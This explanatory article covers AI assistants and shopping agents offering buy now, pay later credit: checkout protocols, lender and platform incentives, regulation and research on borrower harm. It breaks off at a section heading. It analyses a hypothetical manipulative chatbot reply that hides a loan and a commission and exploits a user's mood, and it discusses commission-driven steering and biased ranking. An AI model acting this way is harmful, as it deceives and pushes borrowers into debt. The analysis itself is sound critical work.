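# AI-mediated credit offers and the regulation of machine persuasion into debt

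## What is an AI-mediated credit offer?

An AI-mediated credit offer is an invitation to borrow that reaches a person through a conversation with an AI system. The system may be a chatbot on a lender's website, an assistant in a retailer's app, or a general-purpose assistant. The credit may be a personal loan, a credit card or a buy now, pay later (BNPL) plan, short-term credit that a shopper takes out at checkout and repays in a few instalments, often without interest.

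Shops have long sold goods on instalments, and pay-later buttons are common at online checkouts. Unlike these buttons, an AI system can discuss the loan with the shopper. It can answer their doubts, draw on what they typed earlier about money, and in some cases complete the purchase.

### How buy now, pay later works

The most common US form is pay-in-four, in which the shopper pays a quarter of the price at checkout and the rest in three equal payments, two weeks apart. The shopper pays no interest but may owe a late fee. The lender pays the shop straight away, minus a fee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Buy Now, Pay Later* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

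The US lender Sezzle charges shops a standard fee of 6.1% plus 30 cents. When a shopper uses Sezzle to buy a $100 pair of shoes, Sezzle pays the shop $93.60. The shopper pays Sezzle $25 at purchase and $75 over the next six weeks. Sezzle therefore has about $68.60 at risk after the first payment. If the shopper makes every payment, Sezzle collects the remaining $75 and the shopper has paid only the sticker price. The $6.40 difference has to cover Sezzle's costs and the loans that go bad.

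The fees lenders charge shops vary, and they are higher when the borrower pays less for the credit. Klarna, a Swedish lender, earned an average of $2.69 from the shop on a $100 transaction. Affirm, a US lender, takes roughly 5% on its short interest-free plans and 10% on its longer ones, but only about 2% on loans where the customer pays interest.

Shops accept BNPL fees that are often higher than credit card fees because the credit helps them sell more. The Congressional Research Service cites some evidence that BNPL raises purchase volumes and reduces the number of shoppers who abandon their baskets. The shop and the lender therefore both benefit when a shopper accepts the credit, which makes the wording of the offer worth money to them.

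A credit card holder applies once and can then use the credit line almost anywhere, whereas pay-in-four normally requires a new application for each purchase, often with only a light check of the credit file. The average pay-in-four loan in 2023 was $131. Lenders approved 79% of applications in 2022, up from 56% in 2019. US pay-in-four lending grew from $2.2 billion in 2019 to $43.9 billion in 2023, and the Congressional Research Service estimates about $63 billion for 2025. Many pay-in-four lenders also make monthly instalment loans for larger purchases, which usually carry interest and can run for up to five years. An AI assistant's offer to "split the payment" could refer to either product.

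In the UK, interest-free buy now, pay later (BNPL) credit from a third-party lender is legally called deferred payment credit (DPC). It covers credit that the customer repays in at most 12 instalments within 12 months, according to *PS26/1* (2026) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending.

### Who runs the assistant, and who deals with whom

Up to five parties take part in an AI-mediated offer. The borrower buys something from a merchant with money from a lender. A credit intermediary, which UK law calls a credit broker, introduces the borrower to the lender or arranges the loan. The AI platform is the company that runs the assistant or supplies its language model.

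One company can fill several of these roles. *UK BNPL Regime* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes merchants that offer a third party's DPC at checkout as brokering it, so a shoe shop can be a credit intermediary even if its owner doesn't think of it as one. Several companies can also share a role. Banks that few shoppers have heard of originate nearly all of Affirm's US loans, and BNPL firms often sell their loans to investors.

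It also matters whether the assistant can act or only talk. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that converses with a person and can take actions such as searching, applying or paying. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market scan from the US research group FinRegLab, notes that firms sometimes market a financial advice chatbot as an "agent" when it can only talk.

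Four arrangements cover most of the ground.

| Arrangement | Who runs the assistant | Who deals with whom |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's own chatbot | The lender | The borrower talks to the lender and borrows from it. If an AI platform supplies the model, it deals only with the lender. |
| Shop's assistant that shows credit at checkout | The merchant | The borrower talks to the shop, buys from the shop and borrows from the lender. The shop has a contract with the lender. |
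| General assistant that recommends or displays credit | The AI platform | The borrower talks to the platform, then goes on to a lender or a shop. The platform may have a commission deal with either. |
| Agent that buys on instructions and chooses how to pay | The AI platform, or another firm whose agent the user picked | The borrower gives the agent an instruction. The agent deals with the shop and, if it chooses credit, with the lender. |

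The incentives differ from row to row. A lender's chatbot offers few products and can leave out rival ones without disparaging them, a pattern that Quick and colleagues expect in budgeting apps that banks run. They also report criticism of some AI-driven personal finance apps for promoting cash advances when a user's balance ran low, including to people whom the borrowing would leave worse off. A shop's AI assistant is there to sell goods, and it offers loans to help sell them. In both cases, the user at least knows which business runs the assistant.

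That is much less clear with a general assistant. People consult it as they would a knowledgeable friend, and they can't tell from the reply whether a lender is paying a commission unless the platform discloses it. The danger is steering, which means directing consumers to a product because it pays the intermediary more rather than because it suits them. Quick and colleagues raise this possibility for shopping agents and AI tools that recommend loans.

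A buying agent may put a user into debt without anyone having to persuade them. Suppose someone types "get me the boots, but don't spend more than £50 this month". A BNPL plan on a £120 pair, with £40 due today, satisfies that instruction, but the user has borrowed £80 and may not have noticed. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant". But an agent that follows instructions faithfully can also create a debt the user did not intend, as in this example. As of March 2026, the CMA described early shopping agents as acting with the user's confirmation, which gives some protection if the confirmation screen makes the loan obvious.

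### Being able to repay and being able to afford it

In everyday use, a creditworthy borrower is one who will probably repay. Whether the borrower can repay without hardship is a separate question, called affordability.

A hypothetical borrower, Dana, takes home £1,400 a month. Rent, energy, travel and existing debts take £1,150. She spends about £200 of the remaining £250 on food and the rest on small extras. She buys a £360 phone in three monthly payments of £120, which the lender collects automatically on her payday, before she has bought any groceries. Dana never misses a payment, but each one leaves her with £130 for the rest of the month, so even without the extras she has to cut her food spending by about a third.

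The loan was unaffordable for Dana, but to the lender Dana is an excellent customer, because it gets all its money on time and also earns a fee from the shop.

The FCA divides the problem into credit risk, which is "lender-focused", and affordability, which is "borrower-focused". Its 2017 consultation paper, *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit*, explains why a regulator has to care about affordability. Lenders already have a strong commercial reason to work out who will default, but much less reason to find out who will repay by going without necessities, because those customers can be profitable. The FCA describes almost exactly Dana's case when it says that a customer should not have to cut back significantly on food or other essentials.

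UK rules therefore use "creditworthiness" more broadly than everyday speech does. A creditworthiness assessment, the check a lender makes before lending, has to cover both risks. The FCA Handbook's *CONC 5.2A Creditworthiness assessment* requires the lender to consider whether the customer can repay on time without borrowing more, without missing other payments they are legally bound to make, and without significant harm to their finances. Dana meets the first two conditions and plausibly fails the third.

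Affordability is also harder to measure. Lenders can estimate the probability of default from past data, but the FCA's final policy, *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit* (2018), acknowledges that no established measure can give certainty about affordability on the day of the loan. A borrower may later lose a job or face an unexpected bill, such as a boiler repair. The FCA accepts that some unaffordable loans will always be made, because a lender strict enough to prevent them all would also turn away many people who could have managed the repayments. It aims only to stop lending that is foreseeably unaffordable.

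### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Informing someone means giving them the facts relevant to a choice without trying to influence it, whereas persuading them means trying to move them towards one option. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine. Manipulation bypasses the person's ability to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

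Suppose a woman asks a general assistant whether she can split the payment on a £120 pair of work boots. She has mentioned that she starts a job on Monday, that her first wages arrive on Friday, and that she has had a miserable week. The company behind the assistant earns a commission from the lender whenever a user takes a plan. A reply that informs her might run:

> Yes. You can pay £120 today, or take a loan and pay £40 today and £40 in each of the next two months. There is no interest. A missed payment costs £6. We earn a commission if you take the loan.

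A reply that persuades her openly might run:

> Yes, and I think it suits you. You need the boots on Monday and you don't get paid until Friday, so paying £40 now leaves you money for the week. It is a loan, so you will owe £40 in each of the next two months, and a missed payment costs £6. We earn a commission if you take it.

And one that manipulates her:

> Yes, it's only £40! Most people split it these days, and your size won't be around for long. After the week you've had, you deserve something nice. Shall I set it up?

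If the assistant has no information about stock, the line about her size is deception, which Akbulut and colleagues class as a special case of manipulation. The reply would be hardly better without that line. "Only £40" is true of today's payment, but the reply never uses the word "loan", exploits the user's low mood to make a sale, and hides the commission. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a paper on manipulative dialogues with language models, treats that kind of concealment as critical, describing manipulation as involving covert optimisation for an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly emphasises influence without the person's full awareness or understanding.

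Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sorts the main accounts into those that see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and finds clear cases that are hard to explain under each. Defining manipulation as hidden influence accounts well for the undisclosed commission but poorly for nagging. A chatbot that asks "shall I set it up?" five times in a row hides nothing, yet most people would still call it manipulative.

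Framing is also a problem, because an assistant has to mention either the £40 or the £120 first, and the order will slightly influence the choice. Some defenders of "nudges", which are subtle designs that steer people without forcing them, conclude that deliberate framing cannot be manipulative if some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A man on a packed subway train cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Similarly, the need to choose some wording does not entitle a company to test a hundred and keep the one that sells the most loans.

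Many of these definitions also depend on the manipulator's intent, and it is far from clear that a language model intends anything. A test based on what the system optimises for, and whether the user knows this, avoids that question. It also draws attention to the people who chose the objective.

Manipulation and unaffordable debt can each occur without the other. The woman with the boots might fall for the third reply, repay easily and be glad of her purchase. Akbulut and colleagues would find no harmful outcome, but they would still count a process harm because the reply was an attempt to bypass her judgement. Dana could receive the second kind of reply, which is entirely honest, and still spend three months eating less.

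### The law that applies

Credit licensing and disclosure law governs who may lend or arrange loans and what they must tell the borrower first. In the UK it also covers financial promotions, which are invitations or inducements to take up a financial product. An authorised firm must make or approve these promotions unless an exemption applies. This is the area of law that the third reply is most likely to breach by never mentioning a loan.

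Duties to check the borrower might have helped Dana. These duties fall mainly on the lender and vary a lot between countries and products. In the US, for example, the Congressional Research Service reports that consumer groups unsuccessfully asked regulators to extend the ability-to-repay requirement for credit cards to pay-in-four loans.

Rules against unfair practices govern how things are sold. EU and UK law prohibits unfair commercial practices, meaning conduct by a trader that misleads or pressures consumers or otherwise improperly distorts their decisions. US federal law prohibits unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices (UDAAP) in consumer finance. These rules can cover the invented shortage of boots, as well as dark patterns, which are interface designs that distort or impair a person's ability to make a free and informed choice. The CMA considers that UK consumer law applies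 whether a person or an AI system makes the decision. According to its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible if an AI agent it uses does something illegal.

An AI-mediated credit offer is fairly simple when the lender or the shop runs the assistant. It is more complicated when a separate AI platform does, because the company with the duty to check the borrower may not be the one that held the conversation. For example, a lender receives the message "I'm broke until Friday" if a customer types it into the lender's own chatbot, but may never receive it if the customer types it into a general assistant.

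## How do chatbots and shopping agents put credit in front of people?

In nearly all the systems that companies have launched or announced, an assistant helps someone choose a product, and credit appears at checkout as a payment option beside the person's cards. A few services let people shop for the credit itself. Experian, the credit bureau, offers personal-loan shopping inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, and added credit cards in August 2026.

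### What is live and what is only announced

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. OpenAI has tried twice to let them pay without leaving the conversation.

The first attempt, Instant Checkout, opened in the US in September 2025 with the online marketplace Etsy and with Shopify, whose software runs many online shops. Shoppers could buy one item at a time, and the shop paid OpenAI a fee of 4%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Shopify's president told an investor conference on 3 March 2026 that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*.

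Three weeks later OpenAI dropped that version. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that it had not been flexible enough, so shops would use their own checkouts while OpenAI worked on helping people find products. After that change, someone who found boots in ChatGPT would typically pay on the shop's site, where the shop's usual pay-later button might appear. Walmart built an app inside ChatGPT with its own payment system.

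The second attempt, ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026. It lets OpenAI's personal agents, which the company calls dots, buy things with a user's card. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that it is open only to US Pro subscribers and that OpenAI takes no cut for now. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves each purchase with a check such as Face ID. The wallet works with American Express, Mastercard and Visa cards, and the launch includes no BNPL lender. A credit card purchase is still borrowing, but the card issuer agreed to lend the money before the conversation began, so the agent isn't presenting a new loan.

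Klarna announced a Shopping Search app for ChatGPT on 20 May 2026. The user describes what they want, and the app searches more than 100 million products and shows matches from several shops, with current prices. The user then pays on the shop's own site, Digital Commerce 360 reports. So a lender now helps people decide what to buy, although any loan comes later, on another company's page.

On 12 May 2026 Affirm and Klarna each announced that their BNPL plans would appear in Google Pay, Google's digital wallet, when people check out in the Gemini assistant or in Google Search, including its conversational AI Mode. Klarna describes a button for US shoppers that leads to pay-in-four or, for larger purchases, to longer loans. Affirm (2026) said its rollout would come "in the coming weeks", while Klarna gave no date. Some US shoppers probably see these offers by now, but the announcements don't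 show how many.

That checkout runs on the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that lets agents, shops and payment firms exchange orders in a common format. Google and Shopify developed it, according to Digital Commerce 360. Affirm has drafted an extension to cover BNPL and hosts it on its site for comment, so for now it is one lender's proposal. Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* says UCP checkout will reach Canada and Australia and later the UK. Klarna's announcement covers only the US, so British shoppers could get the checkout without the BNPL button.

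The third route runs through Stripe, a company that processes payments for online businesses. Its Shared Payment Tokens let an agent start a payment with the shopper's permission without seeing the card or account details. On 3 March 2026, Affirm (2026) and Klarna said that the tokens would "soon" support their plans. By April, Stripe's *Everything we announced at Sessions 2026* (2026) told businesses they could now accept agents' payments through either lender. Whether a shopper sees a BNPL plan still depends on the assistant, because Klarna's announcement says the agent has to allow flexible payments at checkout.

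Some businesses do not want AI agents making purchases from them. Constantin notes that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines says it will block them from booking tickets.

No public figure shows how many people have borrowed through these routes. The numbers companies publish describe potential reach, such as Klarna's 119 million users. Digital Commerce 360 found that 273 of the 2,000 largest online retailers in North America accepted Affirm in 2025 and 203 accepted Klarna. Shopify's dozen merchants are the closest thing to a usage statistic, but that figure is nine months old and measures shops rather than loans.

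### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a runner in the US asks an assistant for running shoes and settles on a $120 pair. The clearest account of what could happen next is *Agentic Commerce & BNPL* (Trofimchuk, 2026), from Block, which owns the BNPL lender Afterpay. It describes connecting Afterpay to goose, an open-source AI agent, through UCP. This was a feasibility test, and Block has not presented it as a product, but Affirm describes its own commercial version, in which the shopper makes much the same decisions.

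The agent opens a checkout with the shop by sending a list of the items. The two systems identify the payment methods they both support, and the shop creates an identifier for the checkout. If the runner wants to pay with Afterpay, the agent passes that identifier to the lender.

Because each BNPL purchase needs its own approval, the agent can't reuse stored details as it could with a card. The lender has to know who the shopper is, what is in the basket and who is selling it. If Afterpay approves, it sends back a token, a string of characters that represents this payment without revealing anything about the shopper's account to the agent. Once the shopper confirms the order, the agent passes the token to the shop. The shop then uses it to collect the money from Afterpay, which finalises the debt.

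The table follows the same purchase through to repayment, assuming a pay-in-four plan.

| Step | What happens | What the shopper must do | Whose words are on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product request | The agent searches product data that shops supply | Say what they want | The AI platform's, with the shop's product details |
| Payment options | The agent or a wallet shows the methods that the shop accepts | Pick the pay-later option | The AI platform's or the wallet's |
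| Eligibility check | The lender identifies the shopper, looks at the basket, and approves or refuses | Complete the lender's check | The lender's |
| Choice of plan | The lender offers $30 today and three more payments of $30 | Choose the plan | The lender's terms, sometimes in a display that the platform provides |
| Token | The lender issues a token for the purchase | Nothing | None, since this happens out of sight |
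| Payment | The shop uses the token to collect the price, minus the lender's fee | Confirm the order | The AI platform's or the wallet's |
| Repayment | The lender collects $30 every two weeks | Have the money in the account | The lender's |

The last column follows from which company runs each stage, and a particular app could divide the work differently.

Stripe's tokens have caps on time and amount, according to Digital Commerce 360, so permission to charge $120 for shoes today doesn't have to let the shop charge $300 next month. The caps protect shoppers from payments they never approved, but not from loans they approved after a misleading conversation.

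Control of the wording matters more for that problem. Trofimchuk says Afterpay keeps control of the eligibility decision, the payment terms and the legally required disclosures. Block also wants lenders to show the repayment schedule in their own interactive panel inside the chat, so that the language model doesn't have to describe it. That should reduce errors such as a wrong due date. But the platform's model still writes the messages around the panel, so "that's only $30 today!" could appear directly above an accurate schedule.

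The shopper acts at several points in this flow, and the agent does not take out the loan by itself in either Block's design or Affirm's. That could change, as OpenAI expects users of its wallet to hand purchases over to their agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, though for now this concerns cards. If BNPL went the same way, a spending limit set weeks earlier might replace the confirmation step, and such a limit is not clearly consent to a loan. The lender would still have to check eligibility, though a returning customer might hardly notice.

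Trofimchuk would also like the credit to appear much earlier. He argues that the real value of BNPL in agent shopping lies in the discovery stage, while people are still working out what to buy, because seeing the plans from the start lets them make informed decisions. He is partly right, since a person who learns at the last click that a purchase can be split has had no time to think about whether the later payments will fit. But an early offer also changes the price people have in mind while choosing. Our runner may have come looking for $80 shoes. A $120 pair offered at "$30 today" looks cheaper than an $80 pair shown at full price, which distorts the comparison before the runner reaches a checkout.

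### Who earns money when the shopper borrows

The lender's interest is the clearest, because the shop pays it a fee only if the shopper picks its plan over a card. It therefore loses business when an agent automatically uses the saved card. Klarna complained in March that agents had been doing this "by design", which was "effectively freezing out" other ways to pay. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, an analyst at Javelin Strategy & Research described the Stripe deal as another way for the two lenders to be present wherever people shop.

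PYMNTS's *Affirm Makes Smaller Purchases BNPL’s Next Growth Test* (2026) describes Affirm's business moving towards smaller and more frequent purchases, with shops funding more of its 0% offers. As loans get smaller, it matters more for lenders to be present where people regularly go, so an assistant that people consult every day is a good place to offer them.

Payment firms encourage shops to expect extra sales in return for the fee. Viraj Gupta, a product manager at Stripe, says that adding BNPL can raise a shop's revenue by up to 14% and make orders larger, according to PaymentsJournal's *Stripe Brings Agentic AI to BNPL Loans*. Affirm tells shops in its *Getting Started Documentation* that they can "increase spending" with promotional messages and prequalification, which shows shoppers what they might borrow before they reach the checkout. Both companies earn money when shops add BNPL,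 and "up to 14%" describes the best result, which may be far from typical. Whether or not the claims are accurate, they give shops that believe them a reason to offer BNPL.

A shop needs few extra sales to make the BNPL fee worthwhile. If the $120 shoes cost the shop $70, it makes $50 before payment costs. Sezzle's standard rate of 6.1% plus 30 cents comes to $7.62, while a card payment at an assumed 3% would cost the shop $3.60. The shop therefore makes about $4 less when a shopper who would have paid by card uses BNPL instead, but about $42 more when a shopper uses BNPL to buy shoes they would otherwise have left without. It comes out ahead once roughly one in eleven of its BNPL sales is a sale it would have lost.

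On these numbers, the ideal shop assistant would mention credit to people who are hesitating over the money, but not to anyone already reaching for a card. A checkout page can't easily tell the two apart, but an assistant can if the shopper has just written, "I love these, but it's a lot this month." Some hesitant shoppers only need to wait for payday, and a payment plan helps them, while others can't afford the purchase.

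AI platforms can earn money in several ways, and each gives them a different reason to favour credit. One is a fee on completed sales, such as the 4% OpenAI charged under Instant Checkout, which would have been $4.80 on the shoes. The fee is the same whether the customer uses savings or a loan, so the platform gains from credit only when the customer would otherwise have spent less or not bought at all.

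A referral commission from a lender would give a platform a more direct incentive to promote borrowing. Comparison services for loans and credit cards commonly earn one when a person they introduce takes out the product. A platform paid this way earns nothing from someone who decides to wait until payday, or who asks whether to borrow and is told no. No such commission is documented for any of the BNPL deals above. Affirm's and Klarna's announcements about Google don't mention any payment to Google, and OpenAI hasn't mentioned lenders paying it for users of its wallet. Commissions may well follow if agents begin to handle a large share of shopping, since lenders already have a reason to pay for a better place in the list.

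Platforms can also profit from credit less visibly, through advertising. In its post about UCP, Google presents the Affirm and Klarna options alongside new ways to buy straight from an advertisement, including Shopping ads on YouTube. Stripe has a similar deal with Meta for checkout inside Facebook ads. Suppose that the shoe shop makes $50 on each sale and that two in every hundred people who click its ad buy something. A click is then worth $1 to the shop. If a pay-later button raises the number of buyers to 2.2 in every hundred, a click is worth $1.10, and the shop can afford to bid more for the ad. The platform ends up with part of the gain from the extra borrowing, although no lender has paid it. A disclosure such as "we earn a commission if you take this loan" would not cover this gain, because the platform earns no commission.

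A platform can also act on these incentives without persuasive text, by changing the order in which shops appear. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it said that products with the feature got no preference in its results. But Marketing Dive reported that when several shops sold the same product, OpenAI considered whether each had enabled Instant Checkout when ranking them, along with factors such as price and quality. This was defensible because an easier checkout is convenient for shoppers, but OpenAI also earned a fee from it. A platform could similarly rank shops that offer BNPL above those that don't. There is no evidence that any platform does this, but shoppers could not tell from the list if one did.

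## Does buy now, pay later harm the people who use it?

Most people who use buy now, pay later probably come to little harm. They borrow small sums a few times a year and pay them back. But the credit gets people to spend more, and about a fifth of US borrowers take out more than one loan a month. Researchers know much less about how those heavy users fare.

Nearly all the figures below are for interest-free plans (pay-in-four in the US and DPC in the UK). The same lenders' longer, interest-bearing loans could well be worse for borrowers, but there is far less research on them.

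### Who borrows, and how much

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, collects figures from six large lenders. Its *The Buy Now, Pay Later Market* (2025) counts 53.6 million users in 2023, who took an average of 6.3 loans from each lender they used. That count is too high because someone who borrowed from both Klarna and Affirm appears in it twice. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimated from its household survey that 15% of adults, or over 38 million people, used buy now, pay later (BNPL) loans in 2024.

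The debt outstanding at any given time is small. A pay-in-four shopper owes 75% of the price for two weeks, then 50% for two weeks, then 25% for two weeks, an average of half the price over six weeks. Zhu Wang's *Buy Now, Pay Later* (2026), a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, puts pay-in-four purchases at about $70 billion in 2025, roughly 1.1% of US credit card spending. That implies Americans owe about $4 billion on these plans at any given time. Wang, who assumes that balances fall smoothly rather than in steps, gets $3 billion. Both figures are tiny beside the $1.23 trillion Americans owe on credit cards, so BNPL is unlikely to cause a bank to fail, though it can still be a large part of one household's budget.

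In the UK, DPC lending grew from £0.06 billion in 2017 to over £13 billion in 2024, according to the FCA. Chan, de Mauro and colleagues (2025), most of them FCA economists, report in *Distress deferred?* that nearly 9 million people used it in 2023. The four largest UK lenders gave them transaction records. The average loan was £67, and over 65% of transactions were for clothes and shoes.

BNPL users are worse off financially than other people. In 2022, 23% of UK users were in serious financial distress, compared with 10% of a random sample of the population. Distress here means being 90 days behind on a debt, bankrupt, under a county court judgment, or having a debt sold to a collector. Users also owed almost twice as much unsecured debt, £3,206 compared with £1,674.

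The pattern is similar in the US. For *Consumer Use of Buy Now, Pay Later and Other Unsecured Debt* (January 2025), the CFPB matched loans from the six lenders to borrowers' credit records. People with a BNPL loan in a given month owed $871 more on credit cards and $453 more on personal loans than non-users of the same age and credit score band.

None of this shows that BNPL caused the debts. The same CFPB researchers found that people used a growing share of their credit card limits in the year before their first BNPL loan. Someone whose card is nearly full has a good reason to look for another way to pay, so anyone who simply compares users with non-users will blame BNPL for financial trouble that began before it.

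### Does it make people spend more?

Buy now, pay later (BNPL) does harm the people who use it, though perhaps by less than the most striking estimate suggests. Berg, Burg, Keil and Puri studied an experiment in which a German online furniture shop offered BNPL to randomly chosen customers, so the credit should explain any difference between what they and other customers bought. Chan and colleagues, who review the experiment, report that sales rose by 20%. Between 60% and 70% of the increase came from additional purchases, and the rest from larger ones.

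A 20% rise is more than the "up to 14%" that Stripe's product manager promises shops. Chan and colleagues find the rise suspiciously large, especially compared with the same experiment's results for PayPal. They also point out that the credit resembled a 14-day invoice more than an instalment plan, and that the experiment covered only one shop. One shop's records can't show whether customers who left without buying an item bought it elsewhere.

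In another randomised experiment, Bian, Cong and Ji found that early access to BNPL raised spending by around 5% at a Chinese digital wallet. The experiment ran for only two months, so some customers may have bought things sooner rather than buying more.

Di Maggio, Katz and Williams used US transaction data. Shops added BNPL at different times, so the researchers could compare people whose usual shops had begun offering it with people whose shops had not. Access to BNPL raised both total spending and the share spent on retail goods. They call this a "liquidity flypaper effect", because the money BNPL frees up seems to stay in the kind of spending it was offered for. A shopper who splits the price of a coat could put the leftover cash towards the electricity bill, but tends to spend more on things like coats.

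Chan and colleagues doubt this method because shops don't add BNPL at random. A shop might add it while improving its whole website, and the better website would raise sales anyway. Still, studies with quite different weaknesses all find that spending rises.

The way the price appears may be part of the reason. Ashby and colleagues (2025) found that showing a price in instalments makes a purchase feel less expensive and leads people to spend more.

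Spending more can leave a person better off, as when they buy better work boots and can easily pay for them. It harms them when they needed the money for something else, and sales data can't show whether they did.

### Does it cause debt and missed payments?

*Buy Now Pay (Pain?) Later* (deHaan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of harm. Using banking data on 10.6 million US consumers, it found that overdraft charges, credit card interest and card fees rose rapidly after people first used BNPL, compared with non-users. According to the Miami Herald, the data ran from 2015 to 2021, and the team also compared more than 570,000 pairs of borrowers and similar non-borrowers.

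Matching people on past behaviour can't rule out the effect of a sudden shock. Someone who loses their job in March may start using BNPL and go overdrawn that month without one causing the other. DeHaan and colleagues therefore also used people's earlier shopping habits. Those who already shopped at stores that later introduced BNPL were more likely to take it up, for reasons that should have little to do with their own finances.

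This is close to the method of Di Maggio and colleagues, who likewise found more overdrafts and lower bank balances after people started using BNPL, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both methods have the same weakness. A shop whose customers are running short of money has an extra reason to add BNPL, and those customers would have had more overdrafts anyway. Bank records also can't reliably distinguish pay-in-four from the same lender's interest-bearing loans, so some of the harm may come from the more expensive product.

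Chan and colleagues avoided both problems by using credit score thresholds. BNPL lenders often raise a customer's credit limit when their credit score reaches a set threshold. Suppose a lender allows £200 to people who score 599 and £400 to people who score 600. The two groups are nearly identical, so if those at 600 later owe more on their cards, the extra BNPL borrowing is the likely cause. Many of them won't use the higher limit, so the researchers divide the difference in later debt by the difference in BNPL borrowing. If the people at 600 borrowed £20 more through BNPL and ended up with £2 more card debt, each extra pound of BNPL borrowing would have caused 10p of card debt.

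The team found more than 550 such lines in the lenders' rules and followed about 1.2 million people. Their main results use only the lines where a higher limit clearly led to more borrowing, between 59 and 170 of them depending on the outcome measured.

An extra £110 of BNPL, roughly the average amount people borrowed, raised the chance of falling behind on BNPL repayments 7 to 12 months later by about 2.2 percentage points. That is a modest increase, since roughly 28.7% of transactions in the sample already involved late repayments. The researchers found no clear effect on arrears elsewhere or on serious financial distress. Other unsecured debt hardly changed after three or six months. It was slightly higher after a year, but the estimate was only just compatible with no effect.

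This is the strongest study of the question, and its sample leans towards people with low credit scores, the group regulators worry about most. But it measures the effect of getting a little more BNPL credit, which may differ from the effect of starting to use it. Few of the lenders charged late fees at the time, and more do now. The estimates for income and credit score groups are too imprecise to rule out real harm to some of them, and the team could not estimate the effect separately for people with mental health problems.

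In a study published in June 2025, CFPB economists Cortnie Shupe and Giordano Palloni followed the credit files of first-time BNPL users in the US over 18 months, according to Bankrate. BNPL borrowing rose in the quarter after the first loan and then fell. Other debts did not rise in the same way, and the economists found no sign that borrowers became less able to repay those debts, Payments Dive reports.

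The CFPB had withdrawn its rule on BNPL a month before the June study, which the industry welcomed as vindication. Shupe co-wrote both that study and the January report, which is evidence against reading the new results as a political reversal. The January report described all borrowers, including people with many loans, while the June study examined what happened after a first loan. Both results can be true, because most users can be fine after their first loan even if some of them run into trouble after taking out many more.

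The June study also relied on credit files, which don't usually record US overdraft fees, let alone cheaper groceries, so it is compatible with deHaan and colleagues' finding on overdrafts. The disagreement over credit cards is harder to explain. On that question, the studies based on lenders' own records deserve more weight because they can isolate the interest-free product.

Another worry is that people repay interest-free loans with credit cards that charge interest. Guttman-Kenney, Firth and Gathergood examined UK credit card data from 2021 and found that 19.5% of active card users had charged a BNPL transaction to a card. The share was higher among younger people and in deprived areas. If cardholders don't then clear the balance, a debt that would have ended within weeks can last years.

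This looks less alarming in Chan and colleagues' repayment data, where credit cards accounted for only 8% of UK repayments by value and debit cards for about three quarters. Many people seem to have put an occasional instalment on a credit card, but few financed most of their BNPL that way. Some of those who did will have paid off the card at the end of the month and owed no interest.

### What a late fee really costs

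US BNPL lenders that charge late fees typically charge $7 to $8 per missed payment, up to a total of 25% of the purchase price, according to the advocacy group Protect Borrowers (2026). Suppose a shopper buys a $240 coat in four payments of $60, makes one payment two weeks late and owes an $8 fee. The fee is 13.3% of the late payment. With 26 two-week periods in a year, that is equivalent to simple interest of about 347% a year.

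The figure is useful for comparing ways to borrow $60 for a fortnight. Paying late is very expensive, far more so than leaving the money on a credit card. A flat fee is also a larger share of a small payment, so the same $8 on a $25 instalment would be 32% for the fortnight.

But the borrower in this example pays $8, or 3.3% of the price of the coat, not 347%, and the 25% cap limits total fees to $60 however long the trouble lasts. The annual rate also makes the worst-off borrowers appear to get the best deal, because the same $8 works out at nearly 4,900% a year if the payment is one day late and about 116% if it is six weeks late.

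The rate for a single fee also doesn't show how fees add up for someone with several loans. The National Consumer Law Center (2025), which campaigns for low-income consumers, gives the example of a person with three $100 loans who misses six $25 payments in a month and would owe $48 in late fees, at $8 each. With a credit card, they would have had only one payment due that month. If a collection attempt also overdraws the borrower's bank account, the bank may charge its own fee.

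Averages across all loans look much milder. According to the CFPB, the four lenders that charged late fees did so on 4.1% of loans in 2023, down from 7.5% in 2021. They collected only 59% of the fees by value, or 18 cents for every $100 of purchases. A lender like Sezzle charges the shop more than $6 on a $100 sale. This makes it hard to believe, for pay-in-four, Protect Borrowers' argument that the BNPL business model depends on late fees.

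Nonetheless, late fees on 4.1% of loans can affect a larger share of borrowers. If the fees fell on loans at random, someone with 6.3 loans a year would have about a 23% chance of at least one. The same people probably incur them repeatedly, so the true share would be lower for a single lender. Surveys measure late payments, which don't always lead to a fee. In the Federal Reserve's survey for 2024, 24% of BNPL users had paid late, according to Financer's *BNPL Statistics 2026*. In a 2025 survey by LendingTree, a loan marketplace, the share was 41%, up from 34% a year earlier, as Wang notes.

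### The case for buy now, pay later

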